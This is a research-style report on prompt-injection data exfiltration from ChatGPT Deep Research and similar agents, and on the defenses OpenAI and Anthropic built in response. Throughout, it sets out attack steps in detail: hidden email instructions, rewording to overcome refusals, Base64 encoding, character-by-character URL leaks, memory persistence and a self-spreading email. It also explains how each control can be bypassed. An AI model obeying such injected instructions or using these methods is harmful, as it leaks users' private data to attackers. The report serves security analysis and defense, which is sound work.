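A stricter url_safe would not have helped here. In June 2025 Radware used this route to steal personal details from a mailbox connected to Deep Research, and named the attack ShadowLeak. Radware saw no restrictions comparable to url_safe on the addresses Deep Research opened, so an attacker could collect the data on any server without having to find a domain OpenAI trusted.

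### OpenAI's earlier claim about Deep Research

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of leak in its *Deep Research System Card*, a safety document dated 25 February 2025. The document gave the example of a user who includes an API key in a question about code. An attacker might then get the model to request an address containing the key. OpenAI said it had prevented this by not letting Deep Research "navigate to or construct arbitrary URLs". It described this as a system-level measure, separate from training the model to resist injections.

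The card also reported tests of that training. In the text-only tests, each of five kinds of injection succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time before the training. Afterwards, four of the five never succeeded, and the other succeeded in 0.5% of about 200 trials. But all the injections were designed to change the final answer, for example by making it advertise a website. None were designed to send data out, so the tests did not measure whether the restriction on addresses worked.

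### The attack step by step

In Radware's test, the user had connected Gmail to Deep Research and turned on web search. The mailbox contained a genuine message from a human resources department with an employee's name and home address. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker sends the user an email that appears to be about a company restructuring. Instructions to the agent are hidden in it, in tiny or white text.
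2. The user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and collect information about the process for new employees.
3. Deep Research reads both messages. The attacker's instructions tell it to find the employee's name and home address, encode them in Base64 and add the result to the end of a web address. The email presents that address as a company lookup service.
4. Deep Research opens the completed address with its browsing tool. The request goes from OpenAI's cloud to the attacker's server.
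5. The attacker reads the address in the server's log and decodes the details.

The user approves nothing and sees no sign of the request. The user does have to ask Deep Research to work on the inbox, so Radware (2025) slightly overstated the attack when it announced it in a press release as working without any clicks or prompts. But people connect a mailbox so that they can ask for this kind of work, and the user never has to open the attacker's email.

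### From refusals to a 100% success rate

Radware's first attempts failed. Deep Research blocked a plain instruction to send personal details to an outside address, even when Radware claimed in the email that the user had requested the transfer. When Radware tried to get it to open a suspicious address, Deep Research searched for the address online instead.

The researchers then asked Deep Research about its tools and learned that one, browser.open, could request a web address directly. Deep Research also displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped them see why an attempt had failed. Naming the tool in the email led to some requests, but many didn't go through. The success rate rose when the researchers used the email to blame failures on the internet connection and tell the agent to keep trying. Even then, Deep Research sometimes opened the attacker's address without adding the personal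 details.

The last change was the Base64 encoding, which the email presented as a security measure. Radware reported that this version succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but didn't say how many it ran.

Radware attributes the improvement to the model encoding the details before passing the address to a lower layer of software, which then received only a string that looked harmless. If that is right, OpenAI had a filter that checked for recognizable personal data. Alternatively, the model itself may have tended not to send the details, and the talk of security may have made it comply. Radware couldn't observe the lower layer, and its results fit both explanations.

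OpenAI gave a lower success rate in March 2026, when it reprinted part of Radware's email and said the attack had worked 50% of the time in testing, with a user request almost identical to the one Radware had published. It didn't say who had run the tests or how many there were. The two figures may refer to different versions of the email, because Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. Even at 50% the attack was a serious threat, because an attacker could send another email for free.

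### A fix without an announcement

Radware reported ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025. Radware says OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, but Radware's timeline is the better source and records no message from OpenAI at that point.

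The fix took about seven weeks, much faster than OpenAI's response to the url_safe bypasses. Embrace The Red dates the stronger url_safe checks to around August as well, so OpenAI may have made both changes as part of the same work. OpenAI didn't explain either change at the time. A spokesperson confirmed to The Record that the report had come through the bounty program and spoke in general terms about improving safeguards.

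Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone use the attack against real victims. This is weak reassurance, because the stolen data travels from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, and Radware can't observe that traffic.

### What the rule forbids

Radware described OpenAI's fix in *ZombieAgent*, a report on a later attack. According to Radware, OpenAI prohibited ChatGPT from modifying web addresses, so it could "only open URLs exactly as provided" and refused to add parameters, even when explicitly told to.

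Radware didn't say when this exact-URL rule took effect. It was probably the August fix, and *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news article about Radware's later work, says the rule blocked ShadowLeak. The rule was in force by late September, when Radware reported a way around it to OpenAI.

The rule stops ShadowLeak because the attacker has to write the email, including the web address, before knowing the employee's name. The leak depended on Deep Research taking the name from the human resources message and combining it with the attacker's address to make a new one. Under the exact-URL rule, Deep Research can open the attacker's address only as it appears in the email, without the name.

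Encoding the name doesn't help the attacker, because adding the encoded version also changes the address. A filter that searches for personal data has to recognize every form in which it could be encoded, while the exact-URL rule only requires comparing two addresses. The rule also works the same way on every domain.

The requirement to open addresses exactly as provided matters more than the ban on adding parameters, the named fields that come after the path in an address. In the email that Radware published, the stolen details went into the path itself, the part that names a page, so a ban on adding parameters alone could have missed them.

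The attacker can still learn a little. If ChatGPT opens the unmodified address, the request shows that ChatGPT has processed the email and when it did so. Marketing emails often contain tiny images that collect the same information.

The rule also makes ChatGPT less useful. Many websites put a search term, date or page number in the address, and a person can often reach the right page by editing the address. ChatGPT would have to find an existing link to that page.

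Radware also recommended that companies remove invisible text from emails before an agent reads them, though it considered this much less effective against manipulated agents. Radware, which advertises its own product for protecting agents, preferred continuously monitoring whether the agent's actions match what the user wanted. Monitoring could catch harmful actions that don't involve web addresses. However, it requires judging the agent's purpose, and ShadowLeak's email was written to make a theft look like part of the user's task.

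### Refusal by the model or a block in software

OpenAI could have enforced the exact-URL rule by training or instructing the model not to change addresses, or by building software that rejects a changed address whatever the model does. Radware's wording fits both, since "refuses" suggests a decision by the model and "can now only open" suggests a technical limit.

Other accounts described the rule differently. SecurityWeek wrote that ChatGPT "cannot modify provided URLs". Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* said newly generated addresses would trigger OpenAI's security filters, which implies that software enforced the rule. Both articles reported Radware's findings, so their wording is not independent evidence about OpenAI's system.

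The difference matters because a model's refusals are unreliable. In ShadowLeak, the agent refused at first, but Radware overcame the refusals by rewording the email. Radware described the restrictions as "non-deterministic", meaning that the same request could fail once and succeed the next time. An attacker can exploit this by telling the agent to retry or by sending the email to more people. If a model broke the rule only once in a hundred attempts, an attacker who reached 1,000 users could still expect about ten leaks. For this reason, Willison has argued that 99% is "a failing grade" in application security.

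If software enforced the rule, the program that fetches pages would keep a list of the addresses that had appeared in the conversation and reject requests for any others. An injection could persuade the model to request a new address, but the program would reject the request every time. Such a rule can still fail if the comparison has a bug, if a developer forgets to apply it to one of ChatGPT's tools, or if the list contains addresses it shouldn't.

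Anthropic took the software approach with Claude, its competing assistant. In September 2025 Willison described Claude's web_fetch tool, which could open an address only if that address had already appeared in the conversation. When he tried to make Claude open an address it had constructed itself, the tool blocked the request. Such a block was therefore practical at the time, though this doesn't show that OpenAI had built one.

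Some evidence also suggests that software at OpenAI enforced the rule. The February system card described the restriction on addresses as a system-level measure. Schwartzman had found in 2024 that ChatGPT opened a page only if its address was in the prompt, so part of the product may already have worked this way. Radware had beaten the earlier restrictions by rewording its email, but it got past the exact-URL rule with a method that left every address unchanged. If a more persuasive email had still been enough, Radware would have had little reason to change its method.

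However, OpenAI made this claim in the system card four months before ShadowLeak worked. The card discussed instructions that Deep Research might find online and didn't mention connected mailboxes, so OpenAI may not have extended the restriction to them. OpenAI's description of a system-level block did not prove that the block worked everywhere.

In January 2026, Willison tried to make ChatGPT download a file from an address it had put together itself (*ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, 2026). The download tool returned an error message that the address had not been viewed in the conversation, which is what software enforcement would produce. Another tool, web.run, accepted a short addition to an address but blocked a longer one containing earlier prompts. This seems to be a filter on the address's contents, which is looser than the rule Radware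 described. OpenAI had changed its defenses again before these tests, so they don't settle how it enforced the rule in September 2025.

A researcher could have tested at the time whether software or the model enforced the rule by asking ChatGPT many times, in different words, to make a harmless change to an address and then open it. Identical errors from the browsing tool would have suggested that software enforced the rule, whereas the model was the more likely enforcer if some attempts succeeded. Radware published no such test, so enforcement by software remains unconfirmed, though it is the likelier explanation.

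### Addresses from the attacker's email

The rule prevented ChatGPT from changing an address, but its main flaw was that it ignored who had written the address. An address in the hidden instructions of an attacker's email also counted as provided, so ChatGPT could open it as freely as one the user had typed. Better enforcement would not have fixed this flaw.

OpenAI did treat one source of addresses differently. Radware found that ChatGPT would not open an attacker's address that came from a saved memory. OpenAI could have applied the same restriction to emails, but people reasonably ask ChatGPT to open links that colleagues have emailed them. Limiting ChatGPT to addresses typed by the user would also have severely limited Deep Research, which has to follow links between pages.

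Anthropic's software block had a similar flaw. Its web_fetch tool accepted links from pages Claude had already opened, which an attacker could have written. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. In response, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on pages it fetched.

When ChatGPT opens a single fixed address, the attacker learns only that it was opened. But OpenAI's rule didn't limit how many addresses an email could supply, so an attacker could supply many and work out the secret from which ones ChatGPT opened. Radware's ZombieAgent attack supplied a separate address for each letter and digit.

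## Leaking data one character at a time with fixed addresses

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether an employee has received a job offer from a competitor. The attacker emails the employee two web addresses, along with hidden instructions for ChatGPT to open the first if the mailbox contains an offer and the second if it doesn't. Neither address contains anything private, and ChatGPT opens one exactly as written, so the request complies with the exact-URL rule. The attacker learns the answer by checking which address appears in the server's log.

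With more addresses, the attacker can obtain text instead of a yes or no. The attacker assigns one character to each address in advance, and ChatGPT opens the addresses in the order that spells out the secret. The attacker can then read the secret from the log of opened addresses.

### From "hi" to a full alphabet

Researchers used this method when they couldn't put the data in the address itself. In December 2023, the url_safe check blocked Rehberger from doing that, but it passed nine addresses that each stood for one character, and he used them to leak "hi". He warned that attacks of this kind usually improve with time.

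The check rejected 27 of Rehberger's 36 addresses, which made the leak slower but didn't limit what it could contain. An attacker could use the remaining nine addresses in pairs, with one pair for each character. That gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible pairs, and 26 letters and ten digits need only 36.

The Bing links that Tenable prepared, one for each letter, worked the same way. To leak "Hello", ChatGPT would display the links for H, E, L, L and O in its answer.

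Radware's ZombieAgent attack got around the exact-URL rule, which was in place by September 2025. Rehberger and Tenable had relied on images in the user's browser, but in Radware's main version, ChatGPT opened the addresses from OpenAI's servers, so the user saw nothing. Radware also got the attack to work with images, but found that version less reliable and easier to block.

### "Zvika Doe" in nine requests

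Radware's list had 37 addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space, which it represented with a dollar sign. The addresses were identical except for the last character, and they looked like requests to a service that supplies jokes. Radware used the name "Zvika Doe" to show how the leak works:

1. The attacker sends the user an email containing the list and hidden instructions.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and ChatGPT reads the attacker's email along with the rest of the inbox.
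3. ChatGPT finds the name, changes it to lowercase and replaces the space with a dollar sign.
4. ChatGPT opens the addresses for z, v, i, k, a, $, d, o and e, in that order.
5. The attacker finds nine requests in the server's log and reads the name from their last characters.

Radware's write-up leaves the dollar sign out when it shows the converted name, but includes it in the list of requests, which makes nine.

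A name loses little information when converted to lowercase, but passwords and API keys are usually case-sensitive. An attacker who wanted those would need another 26 addresses for the capital letters, plus one for each punctuation mark.

Radware says that ChatGPT only opened addresses given in the email and never constructed one. Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describe the attack in the same way, but some press accounts said that ChatGPT leaked the data by adding single letters to an address. This report follows Radware's account because Radware carried out the attack. Adding letters to an address would have broken the exact-URL rule, which allowed ChatGPT to open the addresses in the email.

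### How much one request can carry

In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the attacker supplies N addresses, each request goes to one of them and so carries at most log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, that is about 5.17 bits.

A 16-digit number, the length of most payment card numbers, has 10¹⁶ possible values if each digit can be anything from 0 to 9. Identifying one takes 16 × log₂ 10, or about 53.15 bits. With 36 addresses to choose from, each request carries at most log₂ 36, or about 5.17 bits. Dividing 53.15 by 5.17 gives about 10.3, so an attacker needs at least 11 requests.

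| Addresses supplied | Most bits per request | Fewest requests for a 16-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 54 |
| 9 | 3.17 | 17 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 6 |

These are theoretical minimums, and a simple attack may need more requests. To send the number in 11 requests, ChatGPT would have to convert the full 16 digits to base 36, which uses 36 symbols, and it could easily make a mistake. Radware's method uses one address per digit, which takes 16 requests but no arithmetic.

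A longer list removes this difficulty. An attacker could prepare 1,000 addresses, one for every group of three digits from 000 to 999. ChatGPT would split the number into five groups of three, with one digit left over, and look up six addresses. Six is also the minimum for a list of 1,024 addresses. Embrace The Red suggested using thousands of addresses and an injection that teaches the model what each one means. If the addresses stood for common words, ChatGPT could leak a word with every request. However, a longer list takes up more of the email and probably gives the model more chances to choose the wrong address.

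The exact-URL rule still made large leaks much harder. In ShadowLeak, one request carried an employee's name and home address. With Radware's list of fixed URLs, leaking a 1,000-character summary of a conversation would take 1,000 requests. But many valuable secrets are short, such as the six-digit codes some websites email to confirm a login. ChatGPT could leak one of these from a connected mailbox in six requests.

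### Repeated letters and lost order

Embrace The Red described two problems for the attacker. One is caching, which means keeping a copy of something already loaded to avoid requesting it again. "Hello" contains two Ls, but a browser that has already loaded the image for L may reuse its copy, so the attacker's server would receive only H, E, L and O. ChatGPT's stored copies of pages caused the same problem when it opened addresses itself. Radware's example, "Zvika Doe", happens to avoid this because it has no repeated characters.

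The other problem is that a browser can request several images at almost the same time, so the requests may reach the server in a different order from the letters in the answer. The attacker would then have the right letters but might not be able to tell what they spelled.

To keep the leaked characters in order, Radware prepared a separate address for each character in each position. The letter a had ten addresses, from a0 to a9. ChatGPT would leak "hello" by opening h0, e1, l2, l3 and o4, and the attacker could sort the requests by number, whatever order they arrived in. Radware said it made the change to preserve order, but the numbering also solves the caching problem, because the two Ls have different addresses.

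The drawback is a longer list of addresses. Radware's method needs 36 addresses for each character position, 26 for letters and 10 for digits, so a block of ten characters needs 360. Spaces would need another ten, but the attacker could do without them, since a missing position in the middle of a name is probably a space, though it could also be a failed request.

A request to one of 360 addresses can carry up to 8.49 bits, but about 3.32 of those bits only identify the character's position. That leaves the same 5.17 bits for the character, so the attacker doesn't get more of the secret from each request.

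In 2026, Embrace The Red proposed that ChatGPT should either not visit the same full address twice in one session or cache each response for a few minutes. Either measure would disrupt a leak that used only one address per character. Neither would stop Radware's numbered list, which uses each address once but must be long enough to cover the whole secret. Embrace The Red acknowledged that some data could still leak.

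Ayush Paul avoided the long list of addresses in his attack on Anthropic's Claude. His web page claimed that AI assistants had to identify their user before continuing, and that Claude should find the user's name by going through the site letter by letter. According to Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, the site generated a sequence of nested links and led Claude through them. Paul's server could therefore offer new links at each step, whereas Radware had to put every address in the email at the start. If each new address also included the letters chosen so far, as the nesting suggests, no address would repeat and the last one would contain the whole name.

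### A study of secrets split across requests

A filter that searches each request for private data would find nothing suspicious in a single letter. *Silent Egress*, published by researchers at eBay in February 2026, also tested a related method, in which its agent cut a secret into four pieces and sent each in a separate request.

The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small language model. In every run, the user asked it to summarize a web page that contained an injection. The researchers put the injection in one of four parts of the page, such as the title or the main text, and the agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. The injection told the agent to send the secret whole in half of the runs and in pieces in the other half. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

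Splitting the data across requests reduced Leak@1 by 73%, from 0.967 to 0.263. Leak@1 is the share of runs in which the agent's first outgoing request contained sensitive information. Someone who inspected only that request would therefore have found sensitive data much less often. The 73% figure is not the share of attacks that succeeded or got past a filter.

Some of this reduction came from attacks that failed. Across the paper's configurations, the agent contacted the attacker's server in about 99% of runs when it had to send the whole secret, but in 77% when it had to send the secret in pieces. The instructions for splitting were longer, and the agent had to keep track of which piece came next.

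The paper's numbers also contain an error. The paper defines Leak@3 as the share of runs in which any of the first three requests contained sensitive information, so it can't be lower than Leak@1, which counts only the first request. But for the split runs, the paper reports 0.158 for Leak@3 and 0.263 for Leak@1. It also defines a measure of how often all four pieces arrived but gives no result for it, so it is unclear how often an attacker would have recovered the whole secret.

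The researchers concluded that splitting a secret into pieces gets past simple filters, but they tested their filters only against attacks that sent the secret whole. Their conclusion is still reasonable because one of the filters examined only values longer than ten characters, so it would have let a four-character piece through.

The study did not test ChatGPT or any other company's product, to avoid breaking terms of service and legal risk. Its agent also added the pieces of data to the attacker's address as parameters, which the exact-URL rule forbids. The study is therefore only indirect evidence that inspecting ChatGPT's requests one at a time would be a weak defense.

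*Silent Egress* recommends looking for patterns across several requests and limiting how many an agent can make in a session. OpenAI can more easily do both when its own servers open the pages, and dozens of visits to nearly identical addresses on one site would stand out. But ordinary Deep Research tasks may require opening many pages on the same site, so a strict limit would interfere with them. A looser limit would stop a long document from leaking but would still let through a six-digit code.

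### Getting around the limits on memory

Radware's email attack leaked data once. To keep leaking data in later chats, the attacker had to change ChatGPT's saved memories, and OpenAI had set two limits to prevent this. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it couldn't use memory in the same chat. It also wouldn't open an attacker's address that came from a memory.

The first limit meant that a malicious email, which reaches ChatGPT through a connector, could not then plant a memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memories first and use a connector afterwards. Instructions in a file that the user shared could also create or change memories.

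Radware combined these two gaps. The attacker gives the user a file with hidden instructions, and when the user shares it with ChatGPT, ChatGPT saves two rules as memories. Under the first, whenever the user sends a message, ChatGPT must find an email with a particular subject and follow the instructions in it. Under the second, it must save any sensitive information the user mentions. ChatGPT then reads its memories, opens the attacker's email and leaks the data before it answers each message.

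The second limit didn't stop the attack because the web addresses were in the email, not in the memories. As in Rehberger's GitHub attack, the memory held only a direction to look elsewhere for instructions, so the attacker could change them later without access to the user's account.

Radware didn't explain how the rule about saving sensitive information fits with the first limit. Opening the attacker's email uses the Gmail connector, which should have made memory unavailable for the rest of the chat. The limit may have been looser in practice than Radware described.

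Radware also used the memory feature in an attack that leaked no data, so no control on web addresses would prevent it. The attack changed the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

### An email that spreads itself

In another version of the attack, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the user's inbox and leaked them character by character, with an & sign marking the end of each address. The attacker's server then automatically sent the same malicious email to those addresses. An attacker could use this to spread the attack through a company, since employees' inboxes contain many of their colleagues' addresses.

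This version needs many more requests. A 20-character email address takes 21 requests, including one for the end marker, so ten such addresses would take 210. The attacker would also have to add the @ sign and the full stop to Radware's published list. The attack spreads only if recipients of the email have also connected their mailboxes to ChatGPT and ask it to work with them.

### The 81 days before the fix

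Zvika Babo, the Radware researcher who found the attack, reported it through Bugcrowd on 26 September 2025, eight days after Radware published ShadowLeak. Bugcrowd asked for more details that day and got them the next. On 29 September Babo sent an improved version with a reported success rate of 100%. As with ShadowLeak, Radware didn't say how many tests that rate was based on. But according to Radware's timeline, Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September and passed the report to OpenAI.

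Radware's timeline shows no further progress until 28 October, when Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again because Radware had asked about the report. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, compared with about seven weeks for ShadowLeak. This fix may have taken longer because the problem was harder. OpenAI could stop ShadowLeak by forbidding ChatGPT to change addresses, but now it had to decide which unchanged addresses ChatGPT could open.

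Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* noted that Radware gave the date of the fix but did not explain how it worked. Later that month, OpenAI described a rule that lets ChatGPT automatically open only addresses that an independent crawler has already recorded. This rule would block Radware's list of addresses unless the attacker had first made every one of them public.

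## Opening only addresses that are already public or came from the user

Radware's list worked because ChatGPT would open any address it found in an email, even one the attacker had written. Under OpenAI's next rule, ChatGPT would open an address automatically only if it was already public or the user had supplied it.

OpenAI described the public part of the rule on 28 January 2026 in a post by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell. The post accompanied a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

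### How ChatGPT checks an address

The rule rests on a simple idea. If an address already exists on the public web, independently of any user's conversation, it is much less likely to contain that user's private data. OpenAI applies the idea as follows:

1. A crawler scans public web pages and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. Before ChatGPT loads an address on its own, for example to read an article or show an image, OpenAI compares the address with the crawler's record.
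3. If the address matches one on record, ChatGPT loads it automatically.
4. If it doesn't match, OpenAI treats the address as unverified. ChatGPT either looks for a different website or shows the user a warning and leaves the decision to them.

A safe address may be unverified because the crawler hasn't reached a new page yet or can't access a page behind a login.

Radware got ShadowLeak to work by rewording its email, but no wording can put an address in the crawler's record.

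In December 2023, Rehberger guessed that url_safe might look addresses up in Microsoft's Bing index. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI now has its own web index and also uses it to validate addresses.

### Why the crawler must know nothing about users

In ShadowLeak, Deep Research opened a URL that ended with an employee's encoded name and home address. No crawler could have recorded that URL beforehand, because it didn't exist until Deep Research composed it. The same is true for any encoding and any website, including the Azure storage accounts that url_safe had approved.

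The protection would fail if the record also included addresses from users' conversations. An injection could make ChatGPT write an address containing a password, and the record would then include that address. When ChatGPT later tried to open it, the address would match the record. The url_safe check had a similar weakness with addresses in custom instructions.

If the record included addresses collected from users' browsers, it would treat private links as public, because people often visit links to shared documents or password-reset pages.

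Some private information will still reach the crawler, because people post private links in public by mistake. That may be why OpenAI says "much less likely" and doesn't claim that a recorded address never contains personal data. But anyone can already find these links on a public page, so ChatGPT would not be what exposed them.

### What counts as the same address

OpenAI says it wanted to be able to treat "this exact URL" as safe. How strictly it compares URLs matters, because an attacker can hide data in any difference the comparison ignores.

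For example, a check that ignores capital letters in addresses could let an attacker extract data. A developer might reasonably ignore them because many websites return the same page with or without capitals. However, a page called "summer-garden-notes" has 17 letters, and an attacker could have ChatGPT write each one as a capital or a small letter. That gives 131,072 versions of the address, more than enough to have a different one for every four-digit PIN. The attacker's server would log the version that ChatGPT requested.

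Ignoring parameters when comparing addresses would be even more dangerous. Newsletters and advertisements often add a parameter to a link to show where the visitor came from, and the page usually works without it. If the comparison skipped such parameters, an attacker could put a whole password in one. OpenAI could avoid both problems by having ChatGPT request the recorded address instead of the one the model wrote.

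The comparison may have been looser than the post suggests, at least in one tool. In January 2026, Willison found that ChatGPT's web.run tool accepted an address with a short addition. An exact comparison would have rejected the longer address unless the crawler had also recorded it. OpenAI may not have applied the rule to that tool yet, or the tool may have followed a different rule.

Comparing full addresses also solves much of the problem with redirects. Some redirect pages take their destination from the address itself, so an attacker can write a trusted site's address followed by the attacker's own address and the stolen data. A check of the first website alone would approve this, but the full address fails the comparison because the crawler has never recorded it.

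An address the crawler has recorded can still redirect to an attacker. The crawler could record one of Tenable's Bing links, for example, if someone posted it on a public page. But Bing can't add private text when it forwards the request, so the attacker would learn only that ChatGPT had opened that link. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether ChatGPT also checks the address at the end of a redirect.

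Checking the full address is safer than checking only the website, as a case from another company shows. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant that could load images from docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which saves answers included in a web address. Hidden instructions in an email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form. Under OpenAI's rule, an address containing those emails would not be on record, even if the empty form's address was.

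The rule has no effect on data that travels outside the address. In the same month, Willison reported that PromptArmor had stolen files from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that could contact only approved domains. One of these was Anthropic's own domain, where developers can upload files. The injected prompt supplied the attacker's API key, so Cowork uploaded the victim's files to the attacker's account. The upload address was the same for every customer and contained nothing private. OpenAI's stated guarantee doesn't cover this kind of theft, because it applies only to "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself".

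### August, December or January

Sources give different dates for the change. Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August 2025, and he treated the January paper as an explanation of those stronger checks. In its timeline, Radware says OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December but doesn't explain how.

The explanation of the December fix comes from the press. On 8 January, Infobae's *El ataque ZombieAgent comprometería la privacidad en ChatGPT pese a nuevas medidas* (2026), a Spanish-language article that credits the technology site Ars Technica, reported that ChatGPT now refused to open links from emails unless they were in a known public index or the user had supplied them in the chat. OpenAI described a very similar rule 20 days later.

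OpenAI probably introduced the rule in stages. It could have started checking images and links against the index in August, then extended the check in December to pages that ChatGPT opened because of an email. ZombieAgent supports this order, because ChatGPT was still opening Radware's list of addresses in late September. If the rule had already covered those requests, Radware would have needed to get its pages into the index first, and Radware describes no such step in its detailed write-up.

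Radware also leaked data through images, although an index check introduced in August should have prevented this. The images may have passed because url_safe also accepted addresses from text the user had supplied, and OpenAI's software may have counted a shared file or an email as such text. Radware found the image version less reliable and easier to block, which would make sense if a stricter check was already stopping some images. The staged introduction is still an inference because OpenAI's post gives no starting date.

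Infobae is a weaker source on the earlier rule. It says that OpenAI had already limited ChatGPT to addresses from the user after ShadowLeak, but ZombieAgent used addresses from an email, which that rule would have blocked. Infobae also describes the December change as a way to keep ChatGPT off domains that attackers control, but the rule does this only for sites that the crawler hasn't recorded. If an attacker publishes a website and the crawler finds it, ChatGPT can open its pages.

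### Addresses that the user supplies

According to OpenAI's post, users can open an unverified link after a warning, but the post doesn't mention an exemption from the check for addresses they type themselves. Infobae reported that exemption, and Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that, as he understood it, ChatGPT treats an address in the user's message as safe for the rest of the chat.

The exception for addresses that users enter is sensible because people paste links to shared documents and unlisted pages that no crawler has visited. A warning about an address they had just entered would do little to help them. But the exception requires ChatGPT to correctly identify which text came from the user, and in 2025 Tenable found a case where it failed to do so.

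A flaw in ChatGPT let a link fill in a prompt and submit it automatically, using a field called "q" in the address. In advisory TRA-2025-22, which rated the flaw as high severity, Tenable showed that a stranger could write the prompt and ChatGPT would treat it as the user's own. The prompt could be an instruction to save a memory or to summarize a web page that contained further instructions. The link could also select the model and turn on web search.

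The flaw took almost three months to fix. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI released a fix to 1% of users a week later and to everyone by 30 April. On 6 May Tenable found that the problem was still there, and two days later OpenAI asked the researchers for ideas. On 11 July OpenAI announced a protection that relied on a header, information the browser sends with each request, to tell whether another website had led the user to the page.

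This was before the stronger checks of August, so Tenable didn't test the flaw against the public-index rule. The flaw would have seriously weakened that rule, because an attacker could have put a list of letter addresses in the link, and ChatGPT would have treated them all as the user's even if the crawler had never recorded any of them.

Stopping automatic submission solves only part of the problem, because people also send text they haven't read, as in Samoilenko's 2023 attack. In September 2025 Willison pointed out a similar weakness in Anthropic's web_fetch tool for developers, which trusted addresses in user messages. Many programs paste emails or web pages into the message they send to the model, so the tool can treat an attacker's address as one the user supplied.

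### Four addresses under three controls

OpenAI used url_safe for images and links, while Radware described the exact-URL rule mainly for pages that ChatGPT opened. The public-index rule covers all of these. The table compares how each control would treat the same four addresses. The entries for url_safe and the exact-URL rule draw on what researchers observed, and those for the public-index rule draw on descriptions by OpenAI and Rehberger. The url_safe entry on Bing links comes from Tenable (2025).

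| Address | url_safe, before August 2025 | Exact-URL rule | Public-index rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news article that the crawler has recorded | Varied with the site and the page | Opens if the address appears unchanged in the conversation | Opens automatically |
| An attacker's address with private data added | Usually blocked, but passed on Azure storage | Refused, because ChatGPT would have to change the address | Unverified |
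| An attacker's page that stands for one letter and is on record | Passed as a Bing link | Opens if the attacker's email lists it | Opens automatically |
| A link that the user pasted | Passed | Opens | Opens, even if it isn't on record |

OpenAI made the most progress on the case in the second row, because the public-index rule stops ChatGPT from automatically opening such an address, even on websites that people normally trust.

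The letter page gets through all three controls. The newest rule makes it safer for the attacker in one respect, because the crawler has recorded the page and ChatGPT can therefore open it wherever it finds the address.

### Leaking data through public pages

Rehberger argued on Embrace The Red that many people already have what they need for such a leak. Anyone with a large blog probably has at least 36 pages on record, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. A recipe could stand for "a" and a holiday diary for "b", as long as the injection specifies which page stands for which character.

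An attacker without a website has to publish one and wait for the crawler to visit it. This probably takes little time or money, and the server's log should show which pages the crawler has visited.

According to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges this leak in its paper. OpenAI doesn't mention it in its post for general readers, where it warns that web pages may be untrustworthy or contain harmful instructions and that sites may try to manipulate the user. Someone who read only the post could conclude that the rule prevents every leak through a web address, but it prevents only leaks that require an address containing something new.

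The public-index rule could save an attacker some work. Under the exact-URL rule, ChatGPT could open only addresses that it had already been shown, so Radware had to fit its whole list into an email. OpenAI's description of the public-index rule contains no such requirement, so an address that ChatGPT composes itself would pass if it is already in the index. An attacker could publish a page for every letter, then tell ChatGPT to add the letter it needs to the end of the site's address.

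A recorded address can contain a private fact in plain words. If an attacker publishes a page for each country and the crawler records them all, ChatGPT could open the page whose address ends in the name of the user's country. That address would match the crawler's record, which was made without any information about the user, but the attacker would learn the country from which page ChatGPT opened.

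OpenAI could prevent this by also keeping the exact-URL rule, so that an address would have to be both on record and already in the conversation. An attacker would then need to publish the pages and also supply the list. OpenAI hasn't said whether it still applies that rule.

Using public pages has drawbacks for the attacker. ShadowLeak worked with any server, even an unknown one. Now the crawler must already have recorded the attacker's site, so if OpenAI notices the pattern, it can remove the whole site and stop the leak for every user. ChatGPT's requests also all come from OpenAI's machines, so the letters of two victims' data could arrive mixed together. The attacker could give each victim a separate set of pages, but the crawler would have to record every set.

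The public-index rule would have made Ayush Paul's attack on Claude harder, because the crawler would have had to record his generated links beforehand.

Rehberger called leaking small amounts of data straightforward, but he inferred this from how the rule works and said he hadn't tested the feature recently. His reasoning is strong because OpenAI designed the rule to let ChatGPT open public pages. But his reasoning doesn't establish how reliably ChatGPT would follow a long list of instructions, or whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect dozens of requests to one blog.

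### Blocking repeat visits

Rehberger's two proposals, caching pages for a few minutes or banning repeat visits, wouldn't stop Radware's numbered addresses. For a short numeric secret, the attacker would need only ten pages per position, or 60 for a six-digit login code and 160 for a 16-digit card number. Someone who publishes three blog posts a week would have 160 pages in about a year, and a program could create them in seconds.

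The proposals would still help with longer secrets, because the number of pages needed to leak a text would grow with its length. A 1,000-character summary of a conversation would need 36,000 pages, whereas without the proposals 36 are enough for text of any length. A crawler might never record 36,000 pages from an unknown site, and OpenAI would have a good chance of noticing if it did.

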